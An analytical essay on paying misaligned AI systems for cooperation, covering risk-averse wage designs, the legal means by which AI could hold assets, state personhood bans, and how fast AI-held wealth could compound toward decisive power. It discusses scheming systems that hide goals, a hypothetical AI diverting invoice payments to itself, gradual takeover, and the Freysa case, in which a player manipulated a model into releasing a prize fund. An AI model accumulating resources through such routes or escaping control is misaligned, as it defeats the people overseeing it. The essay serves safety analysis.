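# Whether wealth and compute held by AI systems could grow into decisive power

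## Why anyone would pay an AI system, and what the worry is

One proposal in AI safety is for companies to pay the AI systems they develop. A company would give a system money, processor time or some other benefit in return for its cooperation, and would let the system decide, within limits, how to use it. Supporters worry mainly about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Payment would supplement the training that developers already use to try to prevent misalignment, and the monitoring and restrictions they use in case that training fails.

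Suppose training has left an unpaid AI system with a misaligned goal, such as making paperclips, the field's stock example. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down. Its only chance of pursuing the goal is to escape human control, and it would lose little if it tried and failed, because it had nothing to begin with. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose paying such a system so that it has something to lose. It could make a few paperclips with its wages, and it would forfeit all future wages if it rebelled and failed. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, similarly argues in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an agent without cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left.

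Paying an AI system gives it something to lose, but a system that wanted to escape human control could spend the money on escaping, or save it. Thornley and MacAskill raise both possibilities, including the slower one, in which paid systems accumulate resources and gradually take control of civilisation. They still think payment is worth it, largely because they think the sums can be very small.

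In this debate, saying that an AI system "wants" something is shorthand. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the systems need only act as if they could make deals, whether or not they have inner experiences. There is little direct evidence that money influences them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic tested whether letting one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks it disliked would stop it from lying to them. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish. The experiment shows that people can pay a model and keep their word, but it gives little reason to think the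 payment itself influenced this model.

### Whose money it is

AI-held wealth here means money or property that an AI system controls for its own ends, whoever has legal title. How the law might let an AI system own anything is a separate problem. A compute budget is processor time that an AI system may use for purposes it chooses. Deployment access means the money, machines, accounts, information and trust an AI system can use because people have set it to work.

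Suppose an AI system buys supplies for a manufacturer. The firm gives it a card with a limit of $50,000 a month, and the system's developer pays it $10 a month to spend as it likes. The system then pays a false invoice that sends $200 to an account it controls. The $50,000 is deployment access, because the system spends it on its employer's behalf. The $10 is AI-held wealth, and so is the $200 once the system can direct it to its own ends, even though no one meant it to have the money. A cap on wages would limit the $10 but not the $200, which the system got through the access its job gave it.

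When Thornley and MacAskill call an AI system risk-averse, they mean that it avoids risk with its own resources. It could still take large risks with a client's portfolio if its pay rewarded that. They note that most hedge fund traders dislike risk with their own wealth, while their employers want them to be bolder with the fund's. Salaries and bonuses encourage the traders to take those risks, and Thornley and MacAskill would use pay the same way with AI systems.

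Some arrangements fall between these cases. Claude 3 Opus chose where a $4,000 donation went, but it could not have spent the money on rented servers. That is AI-held wealth with a very narrow range of uses. A fund that human trustees release in stages is similar. The range of uses may matter as much as the amount in judging how dangerous such wealth is.

The holder, meaning the unit that owns or decides, could be one running instance, all instances of one set of weights, or a group of different models. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a company can run many copies of a system from one set.) Thornley and MacAskill consider two extremes. If instances care as much about money going to their copies as to themselves, one salary is enough to deter them all. Each instance needs its own salary if it cares nothing for its copies. They recommend paying every instance, to be safe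 in either case, which leaves open how much the payments would total. Transformer adds that a deal with one chat instance may not bind any of the others.

### The proposals

Tom Davidson set out an early version in *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* (2023). He would pay at two moments. An AI system that cooperated with humans when it could have helped other AIs take over would get a very large reward after "the singularity", by which he means a time when people have solved alignment and are rich enough to check cheaply which systems cooperated. A system that admits to being misaligned would get something at once. Davidson suggests setting that sum by what the admission is worth to humans, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars or more. He also insists that the immediate payment pose no risk: humans might run the system in a secure environment, or spend money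 on a cause it cares about, but they should not hand it free control of resources it could use for a takeover. His condition for cooperation is

U(pay) × p(humans win) > [U(takeover) − U(pay)] × p(defection makes humans lose)

where U is the value the system places on an outcome and p(humans win) is the chance that humans stay in control even if this system defects. Suppose that chance is 80%, and that defection would lower the chance of humans winning by two percentage points. The pay must then be worth more than 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, of what a takeover is worth to the system. For a system whose wants are modest, that may be a manageable sum. For one that values resources without limit it is 2.4% of everything.

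*Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, narrows the idea to weaker systems. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its goals and acts strategically to further them. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future after more powerful AI is developed. It should expect its developer to replace it with a more capable model, whose goals may well differ from its own, so its alternatives to a deal are poor. Under the proposal, the company would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the system's interests, and human trustees would make contracts on the system's behalf. Once the company had partly verified that the system was keeping its side of the deal, the system could direct some of the money to anything harmless, such as processor time to reflect on its values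 or a favourite cause. Stastny and his colleagues expect most of the donation to stay in escrow, invested and unspent, until society is stable and better tools can establish whether the system cooperated. The investments would earn returns, so even a deal designed to delay spending would leave a growing sum set aside for the system.

Stastny and colleagues regard trust as the main bottleneck. Developers control most of what an AI system sees and routinely lie to it in tests, so a system offered payment has good reason to suspect another test. In 2025 Lukas Finnveden, also at Redwood Research, proposed that AI companies adopt an honesty policy, a statement of when they intend to be truthful to their systems. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* develops the idea. In the version that Transformer describes, which Finnveden wrote with Mia Taylor and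 Max Dalton, genuine offers would carry a credible "honest" tag, and systems would be compensated when researchers had deceived them for a safety test. A system that doubts it will be paid needs a larger offer, so trust affects how much wealth AI systems end up holding.

In June 2026, Thornley and MacAskill proposed lowering the price of an AI system's cooperation by shaping what the system wants. Companies would train their systems to be risk-averse about resources, then pay them wages or lump sums, in money or compute, with some vetting of their purchases. In return, the systems would do their ordinary work, reveal any misalignment, and help with safety research.

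### Risk attitudes and the price of cooperation

An agent is risk-neutral in resources if it values each extra unit equally, and risk-averse if it values each extra unit less than the one before. Given a choice between $40 for certain and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, a risk-neutral agent picks the coin flip because it is worth $50 on average, while a sufficiently risk-averse agent takes the $40. Neither agent has to value money for its own sake. A system that only wants paperclips will be risk-neutral in dollars if every dollar buys the same number of paperclips and it values every paperclip equally.

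A risk-neutral system that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe will turn down any offer of less than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill point out that by paying this much, humans would give away most of what they were trying to keep, and to a system that might soon be in a good position to seize the rest. The system may also doubt that humans will pay, which raises its price. If it sees only a 51% chance of being paid, it will demand at least 0.50/0.51, or about 98% of the universe.

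For their risk-averse system the two authors recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). An agent of this kind has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is its wealth, counting both what it owns and the present value of what it expects to receive, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Utility starts at 0 and never rises above 1. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $100 gives a utility of 0.63, $394 gives 0.98, and $1,000 gives 0.99995. Everything else in the universe, added to the first $394, is worth less than 0.02.

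The main example has a system with α = 0.01 choosing between rebellion and cooperation. It thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability 50% and bring it some enormous sum, for a utility of practically 1; failure would leave it with nothing, for a utility of 0. The expected utility of rebelling is therefore 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects humans to pay the promised x dollars with probability 51%, and otherwise to pay nothing. Cooperation is the better choice when

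0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Dividing by 0.51 and rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51, which is 1/51. Taking logarithms,

x > (1/0.01) × ln 51 ≈ $393.18

so an offer of $394 is enough. That is a present value, the worth today of a stream of future payments. If the system discounts the future at 10% a year, $394 equals a perpetual income of $39.40 a year, or just under 11 cents a day, which Thornley and MacAskill round to 10 cents. For a system that produces 100 tokens a second (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write), this comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what the leading companies charge for their best models.

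More generally, the required payment is (1/α) × ln[p/(p − q)], where p is the system's estimate of the chance of being paid and q is its estimate of the chance of a successful rebellion. The table applies this formula, and the simpler one for a risk-neutral system, to a few other cases.

| Attitude to risk | Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Minimum offer (present value) | Per day at 10% a year |
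|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 90% | 50% | $81 | 2 cents |
| α = 0.01 | 51% | 50% | $393 | 11 cents |
| α = 0.01 | 50.1% | 50% | $622 | 17 cents |
| α = 0.01 | 50% | 50% | no sum is enough | none |
| α = 0.000001 | 51% | 50% | $3.93 million | $1,077 |
| Risk-neutral | 100% | 50% | half of everything | none |
| Risk-neutral | 51% | 50% | 98% of everything | none |

The price of an AI's cooperation hardly rises until its chance of taking over almost equals its chance of being paid, and then no price is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this weakness in the scheme: a system that is nearly certain of winning will not settle for wages it is less sure of receiving. They have in mind earlier, weaker systems that would suspect a trap in any apparent chance to take over.

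With α = 0.000001, the system is far less risk-averse. It is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so it looks risk-neutral in everyday dealings. The same calculation then gives a payment ten thousand times larger, which is about $3.94 million when scaled up from $394, or roughly $1,000 a day. The authors think this could still be affordable, since a day's work by a superintelligent system would be worth much more. The worry is that a system with a few million dollars could rent computers or hire staff, which it could hardly do on 10 cents a day. The 10 cents is also a minimum, as the authors advise paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more than necessary, partly as a margin for error and partly because AI systems may turn out to deserve it.

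Training for much higher risk aversion would allow even smaller wages, and a system that timid is no threat to civilisation, but it might start to steal. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51% chance of $394 in wages with a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. At α = 0.01, the wages have an expected utility of 0.50 and the theft only 0.09. Once α passes about 0.07, the theft has the higher expected utility.

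Accumulating wealth doesn't make an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) more willing to gamble. Adding the same sum to every possible outcome leaves its choices unchanged, so it accepts and refuses the same gambles with $1 in the bank as with $1 million. Many other risk-averse agents, including most people, will put more at stake as they get richer, which is partly why CARA was chosen. Savings can even make a CARA system more cautious, provided it would lose them in a failed rebellion. With α = 0.01 and a secure $1,000, it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.995%.

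This assumes that training can produce such a system, and the experiments so far are only partly encouraging. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and found that its caution carried over in part to astronomically large ones. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a CARA character with α = 0.01 and trained four models to behave as if they always had it in view. Google's two Gemma models took on the character almost as fully as when the description was in the prompt, while Alibaba's two Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing good bets close to the point where a CARA agent should be indifferent, and all four models shifted towards preferring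 short-term reward. The models were mostly answering questions about imaginary bank balances, and nobody can safely test in advance how a capable system would act with real money and a real chance of taking control.

So small payments are enough only if developers instil this trait strongly enough, and they may not. If they don't, keeping a system loyal could take large wages, and a system that accepted smaller ones might simply be waiting. One question is whether AI-held wealth, saved and reinvested, could compound until its holder had decisive power, meaning enough to prevail over all likely opposition combined. Another is whether such wealth would add much to the access that AI systems get through deployment anyway.

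## How an AI system can hold assets

People who own something usually have legal title, which means that courts treat it as theirs. They also control what happens to it and get the benefit. But it is possible to have one of these without the others. A lawyer who appears on the register as the owner of a client's shares has title, but votes as the client instructs and passes on the dividends. In ancient Rome, a master could let a slave run a fund, called a *peculium*, and trade with it for years. The slave had control, but the money belonged to the master, who could take it back. And people sometimes leave money in trust for a dog, which benefits from the money but doesn't own or control it.

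An AI system can hold assets by controlling them, even without legal title. For example, a system with the password to a forgotten account can spend the money in it, even though no one gave the system the right to do so.

Developers can also change an AI system's goals, a power nobody has over a human account holder. A company that regretted giving a model $10,000 could train the model to return the money, without touching the account itself. The company has this option only while every copy of the model runs on computers it controls.

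### Forms of holding

| Form | Who can freeze it | Who can take it back | After the model's retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership granted by law (hypothetical) | A court | A court, or a legislature that repeals the right | Depends on how the law treats a model nobody is running |
| Company or trust | A court, the bank, any human manager or trustee | Any human members, within the founding documents; a court | Survives if the documents provide for it |
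| Human nominee | The nominee, the bank, a court | The nominee, or the nominee's creditors | The nominee keeps it |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | The issuer, for most dollar-backed tokens; nobody, for bitcoin | Anyone who gets the key | The coins remain, but only someone with the key can move them |
| Promise in the developer's books | The developer | The developer | Survives only if the developer honours it |
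| Allotment of compute | Whoever runs the computers | Whoever runs the computers | Normally ends |

The most direct route would be a law letting AI systems own property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving highly capable systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. The case doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. At present, they write, AI systems are the property of the companies that create them, and a contract with one is unenforceable at best. Under their proposal, people could promise a system processor time in return for a cancer cure, and a court would enforce the agreement against both sides. The system would also need property rights, since a contract is worthless to a party that can't keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein think political rights such as voting are probably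 unnecessary.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that he would let AI systems earn wages and own anything a human can, including stocks, bonds and land. He would limit these rights to systems whose desires persist from one context to another, which he thinks rules out models like Claude 4.5 Opus. People could still own land, chip suppliers and the companies that make AI systems, but not the systems themselves. If people could own the systems, the property right would be weak, because a developer could retrain a system that held assets.

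Such a law would also have to identify the owner. Property law assumes that a human owner lives continuously and dies once. A model's weights can sit on a disk for three years and then run in 10,000 copies. If each copy is an owner, copying a model multiplies the number of accounts. If the weights are the owner, someone has to decide which copy may sign for the account and who looks after it while no copy is running.

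An AI system might hold assets through a company, which is already a legal person, without becoming one itself. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described in 2014 how this could work with a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. Someone forms an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain piece of software decides, then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement can override. On that reading, the company would continue to own property and be run by software that no human has authority over. Bayern and several European colleagues later looked for ways to do something similar under German, Swiss and British law.

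Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's analysis in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. Software could use a company's identity to trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that it was software. American governments mostly don't know who controls the companies they charter. Companies can also move quickly to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for their fees, so LoPucki doubted that any one government could effectively ban companies controlled by software. He expected these companies to do best in crime, because there would be no human to arrest.

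The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts were unlikely to let a gap in company law create a new kind of legal person. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because an LLC with one human member who signs whatever the software asks for can do nearly everything that Bayern's company could. It can also name a human in charge, which banks normally ask for. However, that member might later change their mind, a risk that Bayern's company avoids by having no human member.

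Companies are also cheap to set up in large numbers. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers what would happen if the law made AI systems legal persons with limited liability. Their human owners could split a business among many such entities, each with very little capital, so that anyone they harmed would find little to claim. A minimum-capital rule for each entity would then become ineffective. A cap on each entity's assets would have the same weakness. If the cap were $1,000, a hundred entities run by the same model could together hold $100,000.

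A trust may suit a cautious developer better. Ordinarily a trust needs a beneficiary who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves, and an AI system can't. But the Uniform Trust Code, which most US states have adopted in some form, allows a trust for a purpose, with a person named in the document to enforce it. Such trusts can generally last up to 21 years, though Delaware sets no such limit. A trust to pursue a particular model's goals might qualify if a court found those goals clear enough. The trustee would hold legal title to the assets, and the model would get some of the benefit. The model would have control only to the extent that the document required the trustee to follow its instructions.

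A system that can't open a bank account might use a nominee, a person who opens one in his own name and pays out money as the system asks, perhaps for a fee. If he keeps the money, the system can't sue him, and it can't easily report him to the police if the arrangement was secret. The system's main hold over him is the prospect of further payments, which ends when the model is retired.

Cryptocurrency lets software control assets without a bank or a cooperative person. The network transfers coins for whoever signs with the right private key, a long secret number, and doesn't check whether the signer is human. No company can reverse a bitcoin payment. Dollar-backed tokens are easier to stop, because their issuers can usually freeze them at a given address. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, have both done so. Exchanges that turn coins into ordinary money can also refuse a customer.

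The key to the coins is stored in a file or a piece of hardware on some computer, not in the model's weights, and whoever administers that computer can normally copy it. Engineers can put the key in a secure chip that even the administrator can't read, but the administrator can still switch the machine off. If there is no other copy of the key, the coins can then never be moved. A judge could order the administrator to hand over a key he has, but ordering the software to do so would have no effect.

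The simplest arrangement is for a developer to record in its own accounts that it owes a certain model, say, $10,000. The company would still hold the money and could spend it on something else. If the company went bankrupt, a court would divide its assets among its creditors, and a model that can't make a binding contract wouldn't be one of them. The foundation that Stastny and his colleagues propose would avoid these problems because it would own the money. That might also make the system more willing to believe it will be paid.

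A debt to a model can still matter after the model is retired, because the developer can keep its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A developer could therefore run a retired model again years later, ask it how to spend the money it is owed, and shut it down again.

A compute budget is the easiest holding to cancel. If a developer allots a system 100 processor-hours a month, the system only has permission to use machines that the developer controls, and the developer can withdraw that permission by changing a setting. Unused hours don't accumulate by themselves, because processor time can't be stored. Transferable credits with an outside cloud company are closer to money, because a system could save or trade them.

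### The law in late 2026

No US state lets an AI system own property, and several have tried to rule it out for the future. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and that four of those states have enacted bans: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The bans change little immediately because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to the article, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

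In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny AI legal personhood. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the law to Representative Tammy Nichols, who warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. A second sentence preserves the status of corporations and other bodies that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022. This leaves unclear how the law applies to a corporation that acts only through AI. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argued that Idaho should repeal the ban because it conflicts with the personhood such corporations already have.

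Utah's ban is more thorough. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence. The Utah Code's definition of legal personhood (2024) covers the rights and obligations of both an individual and "a person other than an individual". Utah's courts therefore can't give an AI system even a company's limited standing, which is all that Salib and Goldstein want for it.

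The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is challenging the law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional on its face. The challenge rests on the separation of powers and was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). If it succeeds, Utah's judges will be free to consider the question, but the ruling will not give any AI system a right.

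North Dakota probably doesn't belong on the list. Its 2023 bill began as a ban on personhood for AI, animals and even corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. Liebman points out that the version they passed doesn't prohibit anyone from granting personhood. Tennessee's act, which became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, explicitly excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). So a Tennessee statute that lets a person own land or form a company doesn't give an AI system that power.

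All of this concerns legal ownership, but a model can still control assets it doesn't own. A human member of an LLC can follow the model's instructions, and a model that has the key to a crypto wallet can spend from it. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't address whether non-persons can run a corporation, and suggests that someone might set up such a corporation as an experiment.

Some newer bills try to close that gap. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which had not become law by September 2026, would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. It would not recognize AI systems as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything that an AI system generates or manages, or that is "otherwise associated with" it, would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating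 the system.

Those may be three different companies, and the bill has no rule for choosing among them. Its wording might even cover a fund that a developer had given away for a model's benefit, because the fund is associated with an AI system. The money would then go back to the developer. But a human manager could still follow a model's advice in every decision. And if an AI system had the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet, Ohio could declare that the developer owned the coins, but the developer could not move them. The bill would at least make it easier to sue people who use companies to avoid liability. For example, claimants could pursue a parent company that had deliberately left an AI subsidiary short of capital to escape paying damages.

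A Missouri Senate bill sponsored by Mike Moon would likewise bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies, as KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reported in March. A lobbyist for the state's chamber of commerce objected that its unclear definitions would invite lawsuits. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood 94 to 2, but the bill did not become law, and Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April 21. The bill's sponsor, Representative Maynard, said he would look for ways to revive some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Kentucky may take up the subject in 2027. A lawmaker there has requested a bill declaring that AI is not a person, according to Buczek's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from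 responsibility* (2026).

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, may be going the other way. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, write that the state is exploring an entity much like a single-member LLC that an AI agent would run entirely. They oppose this because they think it would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation, and they want the law to require that natural persons control AI systems. If Delaware went ahead, bans elsewhere would be less effective, because states ordinarily let companies from other states do business within their borders. This is the competition that worried LoPucki.

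The writers at AI Frontiers oppose broad bans but accept that property rights might help a rogue system accumulate wealth and power. They suggest that a narrower law could bar AI systems from bank accounts or the stock market. Such a law would restrict control of assets as well as legal ownership, at least where a bank or broker could tell who was giving the instructions, but it wouldn't cover cryptocurrency wallets.

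### Software with money set aside for it

In the cases so far, AI systems have had only limited independent control over money. Claude 3 Opus had no account, and Greenblatt and Fish controlled the $4,000 until they donated it. They had donated all of it by the time Anthropic retired the model in January 2026.

Freysa, a game that anonymous developers launched in November 2024, gave a model more direct power over money. The developers instructed the model never to release the cryptocurrency in a prize fund. Players paid a fee for each message trying to persuade it to do so, and most of each fee went into the fund. On the 482nd attempt, a player convinced the model that its function for sending money out was really for receiving it, and collected about $47,000. The model's decision alone moved the money, but the model could only approve or refuse payments to players under the developers' rules,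 so it couldn't have used the fund for its own purposes. The episode also shows that someone can talk an AI system out of assets it holds, a kind of loss that property law doesn't deal with very well.

Truth Terminal had far more. It is a language model that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer, trained to post on the social network X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange with the account. That October someone created a cryptocurrency called GOAT around one of the model's running jokes. The account promoted GOAT, whose total market value passed $1 billion within weeks. Admirers and promoters sent GOAT and other tokens to the account's wallet, which came to hold many millions of dollars on paper. The real value was surely lower, because selling large amounts of such tokens drives down their price.

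Ayrey controlled the wallet and reviewed the model's posts before they appeared. He has since set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to look after the model's assets until the law allows an AI system to own them. So humans have title and control, and the model benefits only as far as they choose to act on its behalf. But the money came from strangers who sent it to software they found entertaining. No developer had agreed to pay the model a wage, so a cap on wages would not have limited what it received.

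## How fast holdings could grow by reinvestment

An AI system that saves and invests its wages will get richer, but so will most other investors. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's personal wealth, measured in dollars, grew by 4.2% in 2023, 4.6% in 2024 and 10.8% in 2025. An investor with $1 billion at the end of 2022 needed about $1.21 billion three years later to own the same fraction of the total. A return of 5% a year would have produced only $1.16 billion, so the investor would have gained $158 million but owned a smaller fraction of the total. UBS notes that a weak dollar inflated the 2025 figure, but someone who held only dollar assets still fell behind the Europeans whose currency rose.

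A fixed sum may be enough to rent some computers or hire a few people. But to outgrow everyone else, a holder needs a rising share of the world's wealth.

### The share equation

Let A be AI-held wealth and H everyone else's. The AI-held share is s = A/(A + H), and dividing it by the remaining share gives

s/(1 − s) = A/H

Suppose A grows at a rate a and H at a rate h, both compounding continuously. After t years A has grown by a factor of e^(at) and H by a factor of e^(ht), so

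A/H = (A₀/H₀) × e^(gt), where g = a − h

The difference g is the excess growth rate. If both stocks grow at 3%, or both at 30%, g is zero and the share stays where it was. Rearranging gives the time needed to get from a share s₀ to a share s₁:

t = (1/g) × ln{[s₁/(1 − s₁)] ÷ [s₀/(1 − s₀)]}

For an example, we can use UBS figures to estimate the world's total wealth at around $550 trillion. UBS puts the average American adult's wealth at $696,277 and the American share of wealth in the 56 markets it covers at 35.7%. With about 260 million American adults, that implies roughly $510 trillion for those markets, which UBS estimates hold a little over 92% of the world's wealth.

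An AI holder with $1 billion has a ratio to everyone else's wealth of about 1 to 550,000. A 10% share means a ratio of 1 to 9, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of about 61,000, whose natural logarithm is 11.0. Dividing 11.0 by g gives 220 years at 5% excess growth, 55 years at 20% and 11 years at 100%. Growth here is continuous, so at 100% the ratio is multiplied by about 2.7 each year. If the ratio only doubled each year, the holder would need 16 years.

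These times depend much more on g than on the starting figures. If the world turned out to be twice as rich as UBS's numbers suggest, the holder would need another 14 years at 5% and less than one at 100%. Going on from a 10% share to half of everything would take 44 more years at 5%, or about two at 100%. (A 10% share is only a convenient mark, and what share would be decisive is a separate question.)

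### Saving, patience and skill

Excess growth can come from higher returns, lower spending or more new money. With each item measured per year as a fraction of the wealth it belongs to,

g = (difference in returns) − (difference in spending) + (difference in new money)

An AI system can increase its share of the world's wealth by spending less than other holders. Suppose everyone earns 6% a year on investments, but people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 4%. The wealth of an AI system that spent nothing would grow two percentage points faster, and at that rate $1 billion would take about 550 years to become a tenth of the world's wealth. The most a holder can gain by saving is the gap between the market return and the growth of other people's wealth, which is usually a few percentage points at best.

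The gap could also close if people saved more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. Richer households will control more of the AI labour on that date, so households save more beforehand. When AI labour is allocated in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% when wealth doesn't affect the allocation. But because every household saves more, none gains on the others, and all consume less in the meantime.

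The model can't show anyone pulling ahead through foresight, because all its households hold the same beliefs about when AI will arrive. Maresca took the dates from people who follow AI closely and acknowledges that the average household probably expects something quite different. An AI system that saved in anticipation would then gain wealth relative to households that didn't.

Keeping a saving rate high for a century takes patience. People retire and spend their savings, and when they die their heirs divide what is left. A model's weights don't age, and a foundation could hold money for the model indefinitely. But patience achieves little without good returns. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to young craftsmen at 5% and let it grow for two hundred years, with a large withdrawal halfway. By 1990 Boston's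 fund had about $5 million, roughly a thousand times the original gift. The American economy had grown by a factor of tens of thousands in dollar terms, so even allowing for the withdrawal, the fund had shrunk relative to the economy. An escrow fund that could buy only safe assets might shrink in the same way.

Investment skill looks like a more promising source of excess growth, at least for small sums. According to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, the Medallion fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, with world wealth growing at 6%, $1 billion would become a tenth of the total in about 25 years. But Renaissance kept the fund to around $10 billion, less than 0.002% of world wealth, and paid out the profits because its trading methods worked less well with more money. A trader who profits from other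 people's pricing errors needs errors large enough to absorb the money, and the trading tends to correct them. An investor that owned a tenth of the world's wealth would mostly earn the average return on that wealth.

The richest people seem to gain slightly on the rest. Weekly Echo's *Global Billionaire Wealth Reaches All-Time High In 2025* (2025) gives UBS figures showing that billionaires' combined wealth rose 13% to $15.8 trillion. That total is about 3% of the world's wealth, and it grew about two points faster than UBS's later estimate for the whole world in 2025. The periods don't match exactly, and some of the rise came from newcomers, as the number of billionaires went from 2,682 to 2,919. So two points is a generous estimate of how much faster than the world average people with excellent advisers and access to most markets can, as a group, grow their wealth.

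Returns could be much higher if a system could invest in running more copies of itself. That possibility is part of the question of how a system could turn money into compute.

### Wages and payments

New money can raise a small holder's share much faster than investment returns can. A system with $100 that receives another $100 doubles its wealth without investing anything.

Assadi's proposal would allow AI systems to earn wages by selling their labour. If they did work worth $10 trillion a year, kept all the proceeds and earned only average returns on them, they would own a tenth of the world's wealth in about six years.

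Tom Davidson doubts that AI systems would keep so much of their earnings. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, he suggests that competition could drive AI wages down to subsistence, because companies can quickly build more processors and run more AI workers on them. A subsistence wage would cover an AI worker's computers and electricity, with nothing left to save. If wages stayed higher, Davidson thinks governments could easily tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. That might be harder than he suggests, especially if some countries taxed AI workers less to attract them.

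The payments that Thornley and MacAskill propose wouldn't fall to subsistence in this way. Developers would base them on the system's attitude to risk and its trust that it will be paid, and a glut of AI labour doesn't change either of these. At 10 cents a day each, a billion instances would receive $36.5 billion a year. At $1,000 a day each, a million of the less risk-averse instances would receive $365 billion a year.

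An AI industry with a billion instances would be far larger than today's. The 10-cent wage is about a thousandth of what leading companies charge for an instance's output, so at current prices those instances would bring in some $36 trillion a year. Even so, the margin for error that Thornley and MacAskill recommend can make the payments large. Paying a billion instances a hundred times the minimum would cost $3.65 trillion a year.

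To see what such flows would do, let p be the yearly payments as a fraction of everyone else's wealth, and suppose that fraction stays constant. A holder that starts with nothing and saves every payment will have

A/H = (p/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

or simply pt if its excess growth rate is zero. The table shows how many years it would take to reach a tenth of the world's wealth.

| Money put in | No excess growth | 5% | 20% | 100% |
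|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, once | never | 220 | 55 | 11 |
| $36.5 billion a year | 1,674 | 89 | 29 | 7 |
| $365 billion a year | 167 | 45 | 18 | 5 |
| $3.65 trillion a year | 17 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| $10 trillion a year | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The growth rate matters a great deal at the top of the table but hardly at all at the bottom, where money arrives so fast. A 50% tax on the $365 billion would delay the 10% mark by about 13 years at 5% excess growth, but by less than a year at 100%. At 100% excess growth, a tax on the holder's investment returns would have a larger effect because it would lower g.

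Thornley and MacAskill's example system would accept $394 now or $633 in five years, because it discounts the future at 10% a year. A promise to pay it later therefore has to grow at 10% a year to keep its value. If world wealth grows at 5% a year, the debt will become a larger share of that wealth the longer people put off paying. A system with a lower discount rate would accept a smaller sum later.

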